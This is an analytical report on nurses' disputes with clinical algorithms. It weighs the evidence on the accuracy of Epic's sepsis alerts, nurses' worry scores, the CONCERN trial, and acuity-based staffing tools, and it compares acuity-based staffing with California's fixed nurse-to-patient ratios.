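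High scores still bring in more senior staff. *The Use of a Critical Illness Risk Assessment Tool* (Shah and Heathcote, 2022), a guideline for the Norfolk and Norwich hospitals, lists responses that include an assessment by the registered nurse in charge and more frequent monitoring. A total above 5, or 3 points on any single measurement, calls for a rapid medical assessment. At 7 or more, the patient needs a review by a senior doctor and a referral to the hospital's response team. NHS Lothian's *Acute Services NEWS2 Escalation Policy* (2026), from the Edinburgh area, defines escalation as seeking the opinion of a doctor or a suitably trained advanced practitioner, and a registered nurse usually makes the first call, to a resident doctor. A nurse who thinks that a score of 7 is normal for her patient can tell the doctor so, but under these rules the doctor should still come.

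Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *Deteriorating Patient policy* (2024) requires staff to record inpatients' observations at least every 12 hours. Only senior clinical staff or the patient's whole team can decide to depart from this routine, and the notes must include a senior clinician's reasons. Staff who are worried about a patient can check on them more often without special permission.

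These examples support the hospitals' argument that nurses had given up some discretion to protocols before machine learning. But a British nurse who disputes a score can point to the reading behind it. Beebe complained that she couldn't know why the algorithm had flagged her patient as possibly septic, and a nurse who can't say what an alert got wrong has a weak case when she asks a physician to call off the protocol. A rule that makes nurses ask permission is also a much larger burden with several alerts a shift than with one a month.

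### Fear of discipline

News coverage of the dispute documents no case in which a hospital disciplined a nurse for overriding an alert or a risk score. Beebe complied, and neither published version of Hart's story mentions a penalty. This is only weak evidence that punishment is uncommon, because hospitals keep personnel matters private and a union may settle a grievance without publicity. The threat of punishment could also deter nurses from overriding at all, which would leave no cases to report.

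National Nurses United (NNU) has helped organize more than 20 demonstrations demanding that nurses have a say over AI and not be disciplined for disregarding automated advice, according to Euronews. Bills against retaliation are also meant to protect these nurses.

UC Davis's assurance shows why a general promise may not reassure nurses. Beebe believed she could be disciplined if she was wrong, so her job would depend on how the patient fared. The hospital said it would discipline only an override that was "blatantly against standards of care." This is a much fairer test because it depends on the decision rather than the result, but hospitals can argue that a sepsis protocol is the standard of care. If a nurse skips a step and the patient dies, she could fail both tests. She would also have to rely on her manager to remember, after the death, that her reasons had seemed sensible beforehand.

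The most recent figures come from Black Book Research, which polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 38 percent felt safe overriding AI. Some of the other 62 percent may not have been afraid to override it but may never have had occasion to try. Even if Black Book drew its sample at random, the margin of error would be about seven points. In the same poll, 51 percent said managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching, and 57 percent said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. Nurses who follow an alert avoid this paperwork, which gives them a reason to comply even without any threat.

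Less experienced nurses are probably less likely to resist an alert. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Lansing, said that newer colleagues often trust the algorithm over their own observations, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A nurse told The Sacramento Bee (2025) about pop-ups that appear when she is late with a task, sometimes because she is still discussing it with a doctor. Someone unsure of her skills, she said, "might just do it because the computer tells you." Dignity Health, whose Nevada hospital employs Hart, did not directly address the newspaper's questions about the alerts. Those pop-ups flag late tasks rather than patient deterioration, but they pressure nurses in the same way. Hart had the confidence to refuse a direct instruction, but a protocol can't depend on every nurse doing that.

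Nurses who don't feel free to override openly may do it quietly. In the Black Book poll, 49 percent used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 33 percent were less willing to report a near miss. Nogueira and Gleason describe a home health nurse, Maria, who rushed to a heart patient after an alert about his weight and blood pressure and found him cheerful after a family meal. After three false alarms in a month, she admitted she was starting to delay her responses while she worked out which alerts were real. Such a delay is in practice an override, and it is riskier than an open one because nobody else knows she has made a decision. It also leaves no reason in the record, so the people who set the threshold can't learn from it.

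## Whether the nurse or the alert is right more often

Overriding an alert or letting it wait helps the patient only if the nurse is right. Her accuracy therefore matters most in the cases where she and the software disagree. A nurse could judge most patients on the ward better than the software does and still be wrong most of the times she dismisses an alert. Researchers have often measured the accuracy of alerts, and occasionally that of nurses' worries, but the main studies don't count the disagreements or follow up on how those patients fared.

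### What an alert gets right, per 1,000 patients

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. A nurse who doubts an alert needs this figure because it is the chance that the patient has the condition, before she takes into account anything she knows herself. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags. It matters when a nurse is worried about a patient the software hasn't flagged, because the lack of an alert is little reason to stop worrying if the software misses most cases.

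The best-known test of a sepsis alert is now dated because it covers the first version of Epic's model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. According to a summary from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays.

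Per 1,000 stays, about 66 patients have sepsis and 180 set off an alert. Of those 180 alerts, 22 are correct, a positive predictive value of 12 percent. The other 44 patients with sepsis never set off an alert, so sensitivity is 33 percent.

A nurse who dismissed every one of these alerts without looking would have been right 88 percent of the time, but would have dismissed alerts for 22 patients with sepsis. Being right more often than the alert is therefore a very low standard. The absence of an alert was also almost uninformative, since 44 of the 820 patients who never set one off had sepsis, or 5.4 percent, compared with 6.6 percent of all patients.

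The paper also reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Epic's model got 0.63, where chance would give 0.5, and this was well below the developer's own figure. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version, the low end of which is worse than chance.

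### Missed cases and late alerts

In NNU's magazine, Hwang attributes the finding that the model missed over 67 percent of cases to an August 2023 paper in JAMA Network Open, but the figure comes from the 2021 Michigan study, which appeared in a different journal. She seems to have treated the two papers as one, because the sentence she quotes next, that the model appears to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis," does come from the 2023 paper.

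*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reported a much lower rate of missed cases than the Michigan study. Across 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals, only about 15 percent of patients with sepsis never reached the threshold score of 8. But the researchers counted a patient as flagged if the score crossed the threshold at any point in the stay, and the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score rose once a physician had started treating a patient for infection. The Michigan researchers tested whether the model predicted the onset of sepsis, which is harder.

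Schertz and colleagues measured timing from a point 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Of 1,324 patients with confirmed sepsis, 20 percent had reached the threshold by then, 65 percent reached it later, and 15 percent never did. Among those who reached it, the median time was 68 minutes after that point, or 53 minutes after the order. Epic's alert was live at only one of the five hospitals, so in most cases clinicians were not waiting for it before placing these orders.

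The usual statistics count a late alert as correct, even though dismissing it may do no harm because the antibiotics are already on their way. At Ochsner, most patients who met all three criteria were already getting appropriate care. Positive predictive value therefore overstates how much such alerts help and how much harm dismissing them does. In the Michigan data, as summarized by Patient Safety Solutions, 7 percent of sepsis cases involved a patient whom the alert identified and clinicians had not treated in time. That is about 5 of the 180 alerts in the example above.

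The SIRS criteria, an old checklist of signs such as temperature, heart rate and white cell count, gave earlier warning than Epic's score. They were positive before the mark in 43 percent of the patients with confirmed sepsis. They were also positive in 58 percent of the patients without sepsis, compared with 27 percent for Epic's score at a threshold of 8, so a hospital using them would get earlier warnings but about twice as many false ones.

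Neither study provides much evidence about nurses specifically. In both, the "clinician" is whoever ordered the antibiotics or the culture, usually a physician, and a nurse may have spent the previous hour asking for that order. If so, the alert was even further behind the nurse than it was behind the order, but the EHR data in these studies can't show this.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs, which include the assessments nurses enter in flowsheets. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health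 systems. At each one they picked the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. Scaled to 1,000 patients, with the 2021 result for comparison, the counts come out roughly like this:

| Version and hospital | Sepsis cases | Correct alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 158 | 12% |
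| Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 13% |
| Version 2, Oregon Health & Science University, 2023–25 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 | 26% |
| Version 2, Emory, Atlanta, 2024 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 62 | 25% |
| Version 2, MetroHealth, Cleveland, 2023–24 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 20% |

The study in the first row used a different definition of sepsis, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. The 2026 study offers a better comparison because the researchers ran both versions on the same patients. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. At 60 percent sensitivity, 13 to 26 percent of the new model's alerts were correct, against 7 to 14 percent of the old one's. Even a good model can have a mediocre positive predictive value when sepsis is rare. MetroHealth had the fewest false alerts and the highest area under the curve, but with only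 18 cases per 1,000 patients, even a few false alerts outnumber the correct ones.

The new version can also flag patients before clinicians act. Among the cases it caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, depending on the hospital. For those patients, a nurse who dismissed the alert because nobody else was concerned could have delayed their care by hours.

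The table overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. In a patient's first hour, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alerts there caught about 42 percent of cases rather than 60. The study may also undercount the model's correct alerts, because it counted patients as septic only if they eventually got cultures and antibiotics. If the software flagged a septic patient whom everyone else never recognized as septic, the researchers would have scored that as a false alert.

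The figures above count each patient once, but a nurse may see several alerts for the same patient. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for 8 hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make any of them more accurate.

Many nurses still work with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first. Whether a complaint about missed sepsis cases is still accurate may therefore depend on which version the hospital uses.

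### How often a worried nurse is right

Nurses don't normally record worry as a number, so it is harder to count than an alert. In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues had nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, at the start of the shift and again if anything changed. A rating of 2 or more meant that the patient was deteriorating. The nurses rated patients over 31,159 patient-shifts. Three reviewers, who did not see the scores, then checked the records of 492 cases in which a nurse had been seriously worried or had asked a provider to come. They confirmed real deterioration in 380 cases, or 77 percent.

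The nurses' 77 percent can't be compared directly with the sepsis alerts' 13 to 26 percent because the two figures measure different things. The reviewers confirmed a case if the patient was getting significantly worse and a physician should have come to the bedside, a far broader category than sepsis. The nurses' accuracy also depends on the outcome they are supposed to predict. Only about 6 percent of the patients with the highest worry score were transferred to intensive care within a day.

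The worry score still separated patients well by risk. The usual risk of a transfer was 0.15 percent per patient-day, so 6 percent is a 38-fold increase, and the area under the curve was at least 0.92. Romero-Brufau and colleagues call this more accurate than most published early warning scores, but they didn't calculate any of those scores for their own patients, so the comparison relies on results from other hospitals. Worry can also help cause the transfer it predicts, since a nurse's call for help makes a transfer more likely.

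Hospitals argue that nurses judge the same patient differently. In the study, when a charge nurse and the bedside nurse both rated a patient, they agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses gave only about 2 percent of patients a rating of 2 or more at the start of a shift, and two nurses rating at random at that rate would agree about 96 percent of the time. Unless the charge nurses were rating an unusually sick group, the 93 percent figure can't rule out a good deal of disagreement about patients who may be deteriorating.

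### The score and the nurse together

The Mayo study can't show whether nurses or the alert would have been right more often on the same patients, and neither can older research. A 2015 systematic review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that nurses often described being worried before vital signs changed, but the studies it reviewed worked backward from records. Researchers who start with patients who collapsed will find the notes in which a nurse was worried, but they will miss the notes on patients who worried a nurse and went home fine.

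Dutch researchers came closer to a direct comparison. They had nurses on surgical wards record nine signs of concern, such as agitation, pain, changes in mental state and the patient's own feeling of getting worse. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that this improved on calling criteria based on vital signs alone. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on such scales, explains that this can happen, for example, because a patient having a heart attack may have nearly normal vital signs, and so a low National Early Warning Score, while plainly needing emergency care. The Danish paper *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a finding by Langkjaer and colleagues that neither nurses' judgment nor a scoring system alone is enough to identify deteriorating patients.

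Nurses also seem to want the combination, but with some flexibility. In *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, nurses in focus groups at six Danish hospitals in 2019 found the scores meaningful but were frustrated by their inflexibility.

### Why UC Davis dropped the BioButton

An accurate sensor can add nothing if nurses have already noticed the problem. UC Davis called the BioButton "transformational" before trying it on its transplant unit. Melissa Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts reported a change in vital signs without specifics, while she was already following her own "internal alerts" about the same patients. She says the pilot ended because nurses were faster than the sensor, while the hospital says it ended because its existing monitors did about as well.

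These explanations could both be true, but neither side has published numbers. Transplant patients are also among the most closely watched in any hospital, so the sensor had less to add than it might on a ward where a nurse takes vital signs every few hours. The pilot is decent evidence against the BioButton on that unit, but weak evidence about nurses and sensors in general.

### CONCERN, a score computed from nurses' charting

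CONCERN, the Columbia model that detects nurses' worry from their checks and notes, is backed by the best trial of any tool in this dispute. It looks at when nurses check as well as how often. David Albers, who helped build it, gives the example of a white blood cell count at 2 a.m., where the timing of the test is informative whatever the result. The model turns such patterns into an hourly score, which staff see as green, yellow or red.

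The researchers randomized hospital units rather than individual patients, so staff on each ward saw scores for all of their patients or for none. *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters over a year in 74 units of two health systems, about half of them with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95 percent in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) reports relative reductions of 35.6 percent in the risk of death, 11.2 percent in length of stay and 7.5 percent in the risk of sepsis.

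One number in Casey's article can't be right as stated. Albers told her that 12 percent more patients left the hospital alive, but about 99 percent survived in the ordinary units, so survival could not have risen by 12 percent. The figure may describe how quickly patients went home alive, which would fit the shorter stays.

Unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by about 25 percent in the trial, although the protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed them among the bad outcomes that CONCERN was meant to reduce. Casey presents the increase as timely escalation. That is probably right, since fewer patients died, but it is an explanation after the fact. In a commentary on the trial, Liu advised hospitals to expand intensive care capacity before adopting the system. The trial also left out transplant and oncology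 units, so it doesn't show how CONCERN would perform for patients like Beebe's.

The result's meaning for nurses' authority depends on why it took software to get their worry noticed. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, by CONCERN's developers, argues that nurses write down their concerns in flowsheet comments that colleagues rarely view. A nurse could put a colored sheet in the front of a paper chart, but the EHR has nothing as visible. On this account, nurses had the information and the hospital wasn't using it. The Mayo study fits this account. When nurses gave the highest worry score, they called a provider almost every time, but the provider came to the bedside in only 43 percent of cases. Sarah Rossetti, who led CONCERN's development, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system wouldn't work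 without nurses' expert judgment.

This strongly supports taking a nurse seriously when she is worried and no alert has fired. It supports her much less when she wants to dismiss an alert, because CONCERN detects worry and the trial didn't test whether a nurse who isn't worried is right. A red score may reflect what a colleague noticed on the previous shift, in which case a nurse who dismissed it would be overruling another nurse.

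Because CONCERN uses nurses' worry as its input, it may work worst on the thinly staffed shifts that NNU complains about. A nurse with too many patients can't make an extra check at 2 a.m. even if she is worried, and the model might then score her patient as low risk. This is a guess based on how the model works, since the published summaries of the trial don't break down its results by staffing.

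### What nurses miss

In the Mayo study, reviewers confirmed 68 percent of the concerns raised by first-year nurses and 79 percent of those raised by other nurses. But a false concern is less harmful than a missed deterioration. The study is less informative about patients no nurse was worried about, because the reviewers mostly looked at cases that nurses had flagged. It would not include a patient who got worse unnoticed and recovered on the ward.

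Some evidence of such misses comes from studies of the software. In Michigan, the old alert flagged 5 patients per 1,000 whom clinicians had not treated in time. The 2026 study found that the alert had hours of lead time, and Kaiser's outcome study found that fewer patients died where the alert program was running. None of these findings shows that the bedside nurse was the one who missed something, because she may have noticed and not called, or called and not been heard.

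Nurses can also see a warning sign and discount it because of the score. An Australian review of 23 articles, summarized in *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management*, found evidence that nurses rely heavily on early warning scores rather than on assessing the patient. It also found that low confidence and past encounters with the rapid response team keep some nurses from using the scores properly. A low score gives such a nurse a reason not to call for help when she otherwise might have.

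An accurate alert doesn't necessarily help the nurse. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) tested an early system on general medical wards. Among patients who set off an alert, 10.4 percent died, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. Yet patients whose alerts were sent to a nurse were no less likely to die or need intensive care than patients whose alerts were sent to no one. The nurses may have already known these patients were at risk, or they may have had no means of acting on the alerts, a problem Kaiser hired dedicated response nurses to solve.

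## Whether acuity scores count the work, and who can correct them

Researchers can check a sepsis alert against whether the patient had sepsis, but they can't check an acuity score the same way because no record shows how many hours of nursing a patient needed. The chart shows only what staff had time to do and write down. Anyone testing a score therefore has to compare it with nurses' opinions, and the unions say those opinions should have determined how much nursing the patient needed all along.

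### What the tools take in

*Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard rules of Epic's tool as a teaching hospital in Oregon installed them in 2018. A patient collects points for assessments, admission or discharge, medications, risks, help with daily activities, wounds, and lines, drains and airways. The software uses physicians' orders and nurses' charting to determine how often each task comes up. The points have no unit and no maximum, so each hospital must decide how many hours of work 400 points represent. The average nurse's assignment scored 96 in labor and delivery and 554 on the adult ward, but that doesn't mean the ward nurses worked nearly six times as hard. Hospitals can rewrite the rules, but according to the researchers they do so sparingly because custom rules make later software upgrades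 more work.

Oracle's Clairvia starts from the patient's condition. Children's Minnesota's *Clairvia* (2021), a guide for charge nurses, explains that the software sorts charting into 16 categories from a standard list of patient outcomes and compares each patient with a healthy child at home. It reads flowsheets, forms, intravenous medications, laboratory results and care plans, and it collects a score every four hours, at 1, 5 and 9 o'clock, day and night. According to a glossary that Texas Health hosts for its Clairvia users, each acuity level has its own staffing ratios. By default, the hospital settles staffing two hours before the next shift starts. With those settings, anything nurses chart after 5 p.m. is too late to affect staffing for a shift that starts at 7 p.m.

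Some tools also count expected work. *Geographic Rounding on Young Adults With Childhood-Onset Chronic Conditions*, a study of how one hospital grouped its patients, used a proprietary nursing workload tool that scores each patient hourly from recent charting, active orders and expected tasks. An order for a transfusion tonight can raise the score before a nurse has charted anything.

### What nurses say is missing

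Kaiser nurses told Hwang that Epic gives too little credit for immunoglobulin infusions and for continuous bladder irrigation, in which fluid runs through a catheter to keep clots from forming. Nurses must return to the room repeatedly for both. Deb Capistrano, the San Francisco nurse, teaches patients from admission onward, but she said the system awards education points only once a discharge is active. Craig Cedotal, who treats children with cancer in Oakland, described spending hours preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before the child arrives. He called the score "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a measure of what the unit needs.

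Allysha Shin complained that Keck did not staff her neurological intensive care unit for patients who had yet to arrive. The unit can admit six to eight patients in a shift, some of them emergencies. She said that hours for resource nurses, who help wherever the unit needs them, began to shrink after Keck adopted Clairvia. Managers replied that they would staff only for the patients present at that moment.

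A hospital could fix the teaching problem right away by awarding the points from admission. Cedotal's problem is harder, since the unit's total may not include a child who hasn't arrived. Clairvia already offers a partial solution for admissions. At Children's Minnesota, charge nurses can enter "future arrivals" as placeholders, so a unit that usually gets six could plan for them if its managers agreed to pay for nurses whose patients might not come. The Swiss study *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover* gives Shin some support. Over five years on five internal medicine units, nurses were more likely to report a high workload on shifts when more patients came and went.

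It is hardest to tell whether acuity scores count emotional care. The outcome list behind Clairvia has headings for psychosocial health, health knowledge and family health, which could cover it. But the list rates how the patient is doing, and an hour spent with a frightened family may not change that rating. *They don't know what it's really like* (2025), a study of cardiac nurses, likewise starts from the premise that workload measures often miss the complexity of the job.

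Clairvia lets staff add hours by hand. Northern Light Health's *Creating a Patient Event* (2024) tells units how to record a "patient event," such as one-to-one care. If the software estimates 4.5 hours for a patient and a nurse spends an extra hour at the bedside, the unit can raise the figure to 5.5. It can also replace the estimate entirely, as in one of the guide's examples, where 1.26 hours becomes 12. Units can therefore correct Clairvia's output on the spot, which they can't do with Asante's Epic scores. But someone has to find the time to enter the event. A second Northern Light guide, *Productivity for Demand and Outcomes-driven Acuity Report* (2024), shows managers how to compare the hours they scheduled with a target that includes these events, so a charge nurse who adds hours is also accounting for her staffing to the people who watch the budget.

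### A ward with twenty patients

A hypothetical medical ward has twenty patients and 12-hour shifts. Nurses chart 2.4 hours of care per patient per shift, so the software counts 48 hours and the hospital sends four nurses. If each patient also takes 0.6 hours (36 minutes) of teaching, comfort and checking that nobody charts, the ward has 60 hours of work and needs a fifth nurse. The four nurses must skip the extra 12 hours of work, rush it, or stay late.

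The unions say that nurses on a short-staffed shift chart late, which lowers the acuity score and leaves another shift short-staffed. Cathy Kennedy, a Kaiser nurse and union leader, warned during the 2024 protest that the next shift could be short-staffed if nurses don't chart right away, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

Whether that happens on the invented ward depends on how much charting is late and how the hospital rounds the numbers. The four nurses are 12 hours short. If each missing hour causes 15 minutes of countable work to be charted after the software's deadline, the next score drops by 3 hours, to 45.

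| Countable work charted too late, per missing staff hour | Score after a four-nurse shift | Nurses next shift if the hospital rounds up | Where staffing settles if it rounds down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 45 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 42 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 60 minutes | 36 hours | 3, then fewer | Keeps falling |

In this arithmetic, the cycle usually stops. If a hospital rounds up, the cycle has no effect unless charting falls behind by about an hour for every nursing hour missing. At that rate the ward would eventually lose all its nurses, which suggests the assumption is too extreme. If the hospital rounds down, the ward loses one nurse and stays there. Late entries might also appear in the next reading and raise the score again. The original undercount does steadier damage because it leaves the ward without its fifth nurse on every shift, even when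 everyone charts on time.

There is decent evidence for the first half of the cycle. Womack and colleagues list delayed charting among the possible reasons why scores and nurses disagree. The best example is Asante, which switched to abbreviated "disaster charting" during the COVID surge of 2021. It told staff that this made the scores less accurate, and its task force put the next phase of the project on hold. So the scores became less reliable when the hospitals were most stretched. No one has published a measurement of the second half, in which a low score leaves the next shift a nurse short. It can't happen where the score doesn't set staffing, as at Children's Minnesota, which staffs each shift from a fixed matrix and uses Clairvia to divide up patients and track trends.

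The tools also reward nurses for charting more. In the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses' *Nursing Workload Tool to Assist With Unit Staffing*, Kelsey Jones, who coordinates Sentara's acuity tool, says the score reflects the work better when staff are more pointed about what they document and how often. That is good advice for getting an accurate score, but on a short-staffed shift, nurses who follow it to protect the next day's staffing spend time charting that their current patients could use.

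### UCLA's surveys and the published tests

UCLA Health has the most extensive public check of an acuity-scoring tool by the nurses who work with it. It has received 15,000 nurse surveys since it introduced the tool in 2021. In early 2024, nurses completed 1,467 surveys, one per patient, and 174 (about 12 percent) showed a mismatch between the nurse's view and the score. Agreement was therefore about 88 percent, above UCLA's standard of 80 percent.

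This seems to contradict NNU's survey, in which 69 percent of nurses whose employers use such scores said the computer's measurement didn't match their own. Both figures can be right, because UCLA counted patients while NNU asked nurses for an overall judgment. If the score is off for 12 percent of patients, a nurse with four patients will find at least one mismatch on about 40 percent of shifts, and after a couple of weeks nearly every nurse will have seen one.

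A bigger limitation of UCLA's check is that it can't detect work the tool misses for every patient. Stesha Selsky, the nurse informaticist who helped set it up, said nurses ranked their patients from most to least difficult so that her team could see whether the scores ran in the same order. On the invented ward, every patient's score is 0.6 hours too low but the order is perfect, so the tool would pass and the ward would still lack a fifth nurse. UCLA did test whether a charge nurse can use the scores to divide patients fairly, and the review found that charge nurses were already balancing assignments well.

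Twenty-six volunteer nurses reviewed the charts behind the mismatches and found late or missing charting, missing psychosocial notes, medications and transfusions that had finished, and patients who had just arrived or left. Several of these are on the unions' list. Agreement had also fallen, from 98 percent in the first year to just under 90. Ida Anderson, a director of nursing, took this to mean that nurses had thought of more things they needed to document. It could equally mean that they had stopped accepting the tool's scores when in doubt.

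Peer-reviewed tests of acuity systems are scarce, and *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* notes that little has been published on automating them. The Oregon study, which uses data from 2018, is still the closest test of Epic's standard rules. For 12 weeks, Womack and colleagues hid the scores from nurses on six units and asked them, about four hours into the shift, whether their assignment was appropriate given the number of patients and the care those patients required. They then matched 2,521 answers from 454 nurses with the scores from the start of the shift.

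Higher scores went with lower ratings, as they should, but only weakly. The correlation ranged from −0.09 in labor and delivery to −0.23 in pediatric intensive care. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Even in pediatric intensive care, the score accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in how nurses ranked their assignments. On the adult ward, the kind in the invented example, the researchers couldn't distinguish the link from chance. They concluded that the scores were useful but that nurses have to interpret them.

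The study offers only limited support to either side. Nurses called their assignment appropriate in about 95 percent of answers, which left little variation for any score to predict. If charge nurses had already balanced the workload by judgment, nurses would be equally satisfied with assignments scored as heavy or light. Nurses may also have overstated their satisfaction, since they answered aloud to colleagues in a profession that, as the researchers point out, admires people who can handle their patients. The study tested Epic's rules before the hospital adapted them, so a tool corrected locally for years might do better.

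The Swiss researchers ran into a related problem. A machine-learning model they tried on their routine data was poor at telling high-workload shifts from others. Ratings also clustered more by nurse than by unit, meaning that some nurses report heavy shifts more readily than colleagues on the same ward. This is awkward both for hospitals that want to automate the judgment and for a union that wants to give it to whichever nurse is on duty.

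Bacon, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Nursing Workload Intensity Staffing Model*, compared outcomes before and after the introduction of a point-based tool for staffing by workload. Nurses rated the fairness of patient assignments about the same (3.7 before, 3.6 after), but patients fell less often and fewer falls caused injury. Rates of two common hospital infections didn't change. Other improvements over the same period may explain this, so the result is hopeful but doesn't show that the tool reduced falls.

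### What Keck and Kaiser nurses won

The nurses at Keck Medicine of USC had used an older acuity system that gave clear examples of each level and let them write in why a patient deserved a higher one. They thought Clairvia was less transparent. According to Hwang, they demanded to bargain and asked for a written commitment that bedside nurses would continue to classify patients. According to NNU director Bonnie Castillo's account in National Nurse (2024), the union's magazine, the university refused at first, then gave in a few days before a picket the nurses had planned. The resulting memo left the final decision on nursing hours to a registered nurse. The university also stated that it did not intend to replace its nurses' expertise with AI.

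The memo restores something the nurses had before, in a stronger form. But it doesn't specify which registered nurse has the final say, and a nursing supervisor is also a registered nurse. Shin reads it as meaning the nurse at the bedside, and she expects her colleagues to enforce it by speaking up. If Keck's version of Clairvia has the same patient events as Northern Light's, the hospital could easily be held to the memo. The nurse's decision could be entered into the system as hours, and the hospital's own reports would show any gap between those hours and the staff on duty.

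Castillo wrote in National Nurse that Epic's acuity system at Kaiser "systematically lowballs" the number of nurses patients need. She said the nurses' union used bargaining and organizing to get an oversight committee of nurses that pushes to make the system safer. The union also won an "Acute Staffing Shortage" policy, under which Kaiser must do more to bring in staff and lighten nurses' loads whenever Epic's figure is higher than the number of nurses on the unit.

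The policy makes the score binding on management. Even a score that underestimates the work is worth enforcing if it often requires more nurses than Kaiser provides. But the policy would change nothing on the invented ward, which already has the four nurses the score requires. The policy can only be as good as the scoring rules, so the committee matters more than it sounds. Castillo says that the committee "pushes," but she doesn't claim that it can change a rule by its own vote.

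Kaiser Permanente's yearly validation could in principle catch the missing hours. Kaiser says that in the 2024 round at one hospital, nurses picked low-, medium- and high-acuity patients from their own assignments and checked the scores against their clinical judgment. It has not published the rate of agreement there, which would be useful to compare with UCLA's.

### Fixed ratios or staffing by acuity

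California required acuity systems before it required nurse-to-patient ratios. The definition in the California Code of Regulations took effect in December 1996. A hospital must predict each patient's needs and validate the amount of care that each category of patient requires on each unit and shift. It must test that validation every year, or sooner if the patients or the mix of staff change. Checking only whether scores put patients in the right order would not test the amount of care they require.

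Nurses were not satisfied, and the California Nurses Association (CNA) sponsored a law on nurse-to-patient ratios that passed in 1999. As the union recounts in *Acute Psychiatric Hospital Safe Registered Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios* (2025), the ratios took effect in January 2004, after three years of rulemaking and years of litigation. The ratios didn't replace the acuity systems. *R-37-01* (2003), the amendment that wrote the ratios into the code, excludes from them any care that doesn't require a licensed nurse and assigns that care to the classification system.

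The state regulator, the California Department of Public Health (CDPH), has emphasized acuity. In *AFL 07-26*, a letter to hospitals, it said that attention to the classification system and patients' needs was "far more important" than the minimum numbers. According to the California Hospital Association, CDPH inspectors look at both and also review the written staffing plan.

The dispute is over what happens if a state has only staffing ratios or only acuity-based staffing. Hospitals argue for acuity scores because a ratio treats all patients as needing the same amount of care. On the hypothetical ward of 20 patients, a quiet night with 1.8 hours of care per patient is 36 hours of work, enough for three nurses on 12-hour shifts, but California's limit of five patients per nurse on such wards requires four. On the busy shift, with 60 hours of work, the ratio still requires only four nurses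 when five are needed. With an accurate score, the hospital would assign three nurses one night and five the next, at the same total cost as four on both.

The California Nurses Association argues that the score won't be accurate and that errors will favor whoever pays. In its *Comments on Questions for Stakeholder Meeting* (2025), a letter to the state about psychiatric hospitals, the union wrote that general hospitals often adjust their classification systems to fit a budget. If the software misses a fifth of the work, as on the invented ward, the ward gets three nurses on the quiet night and four on the busy one, and the patients on the busy night lose out.

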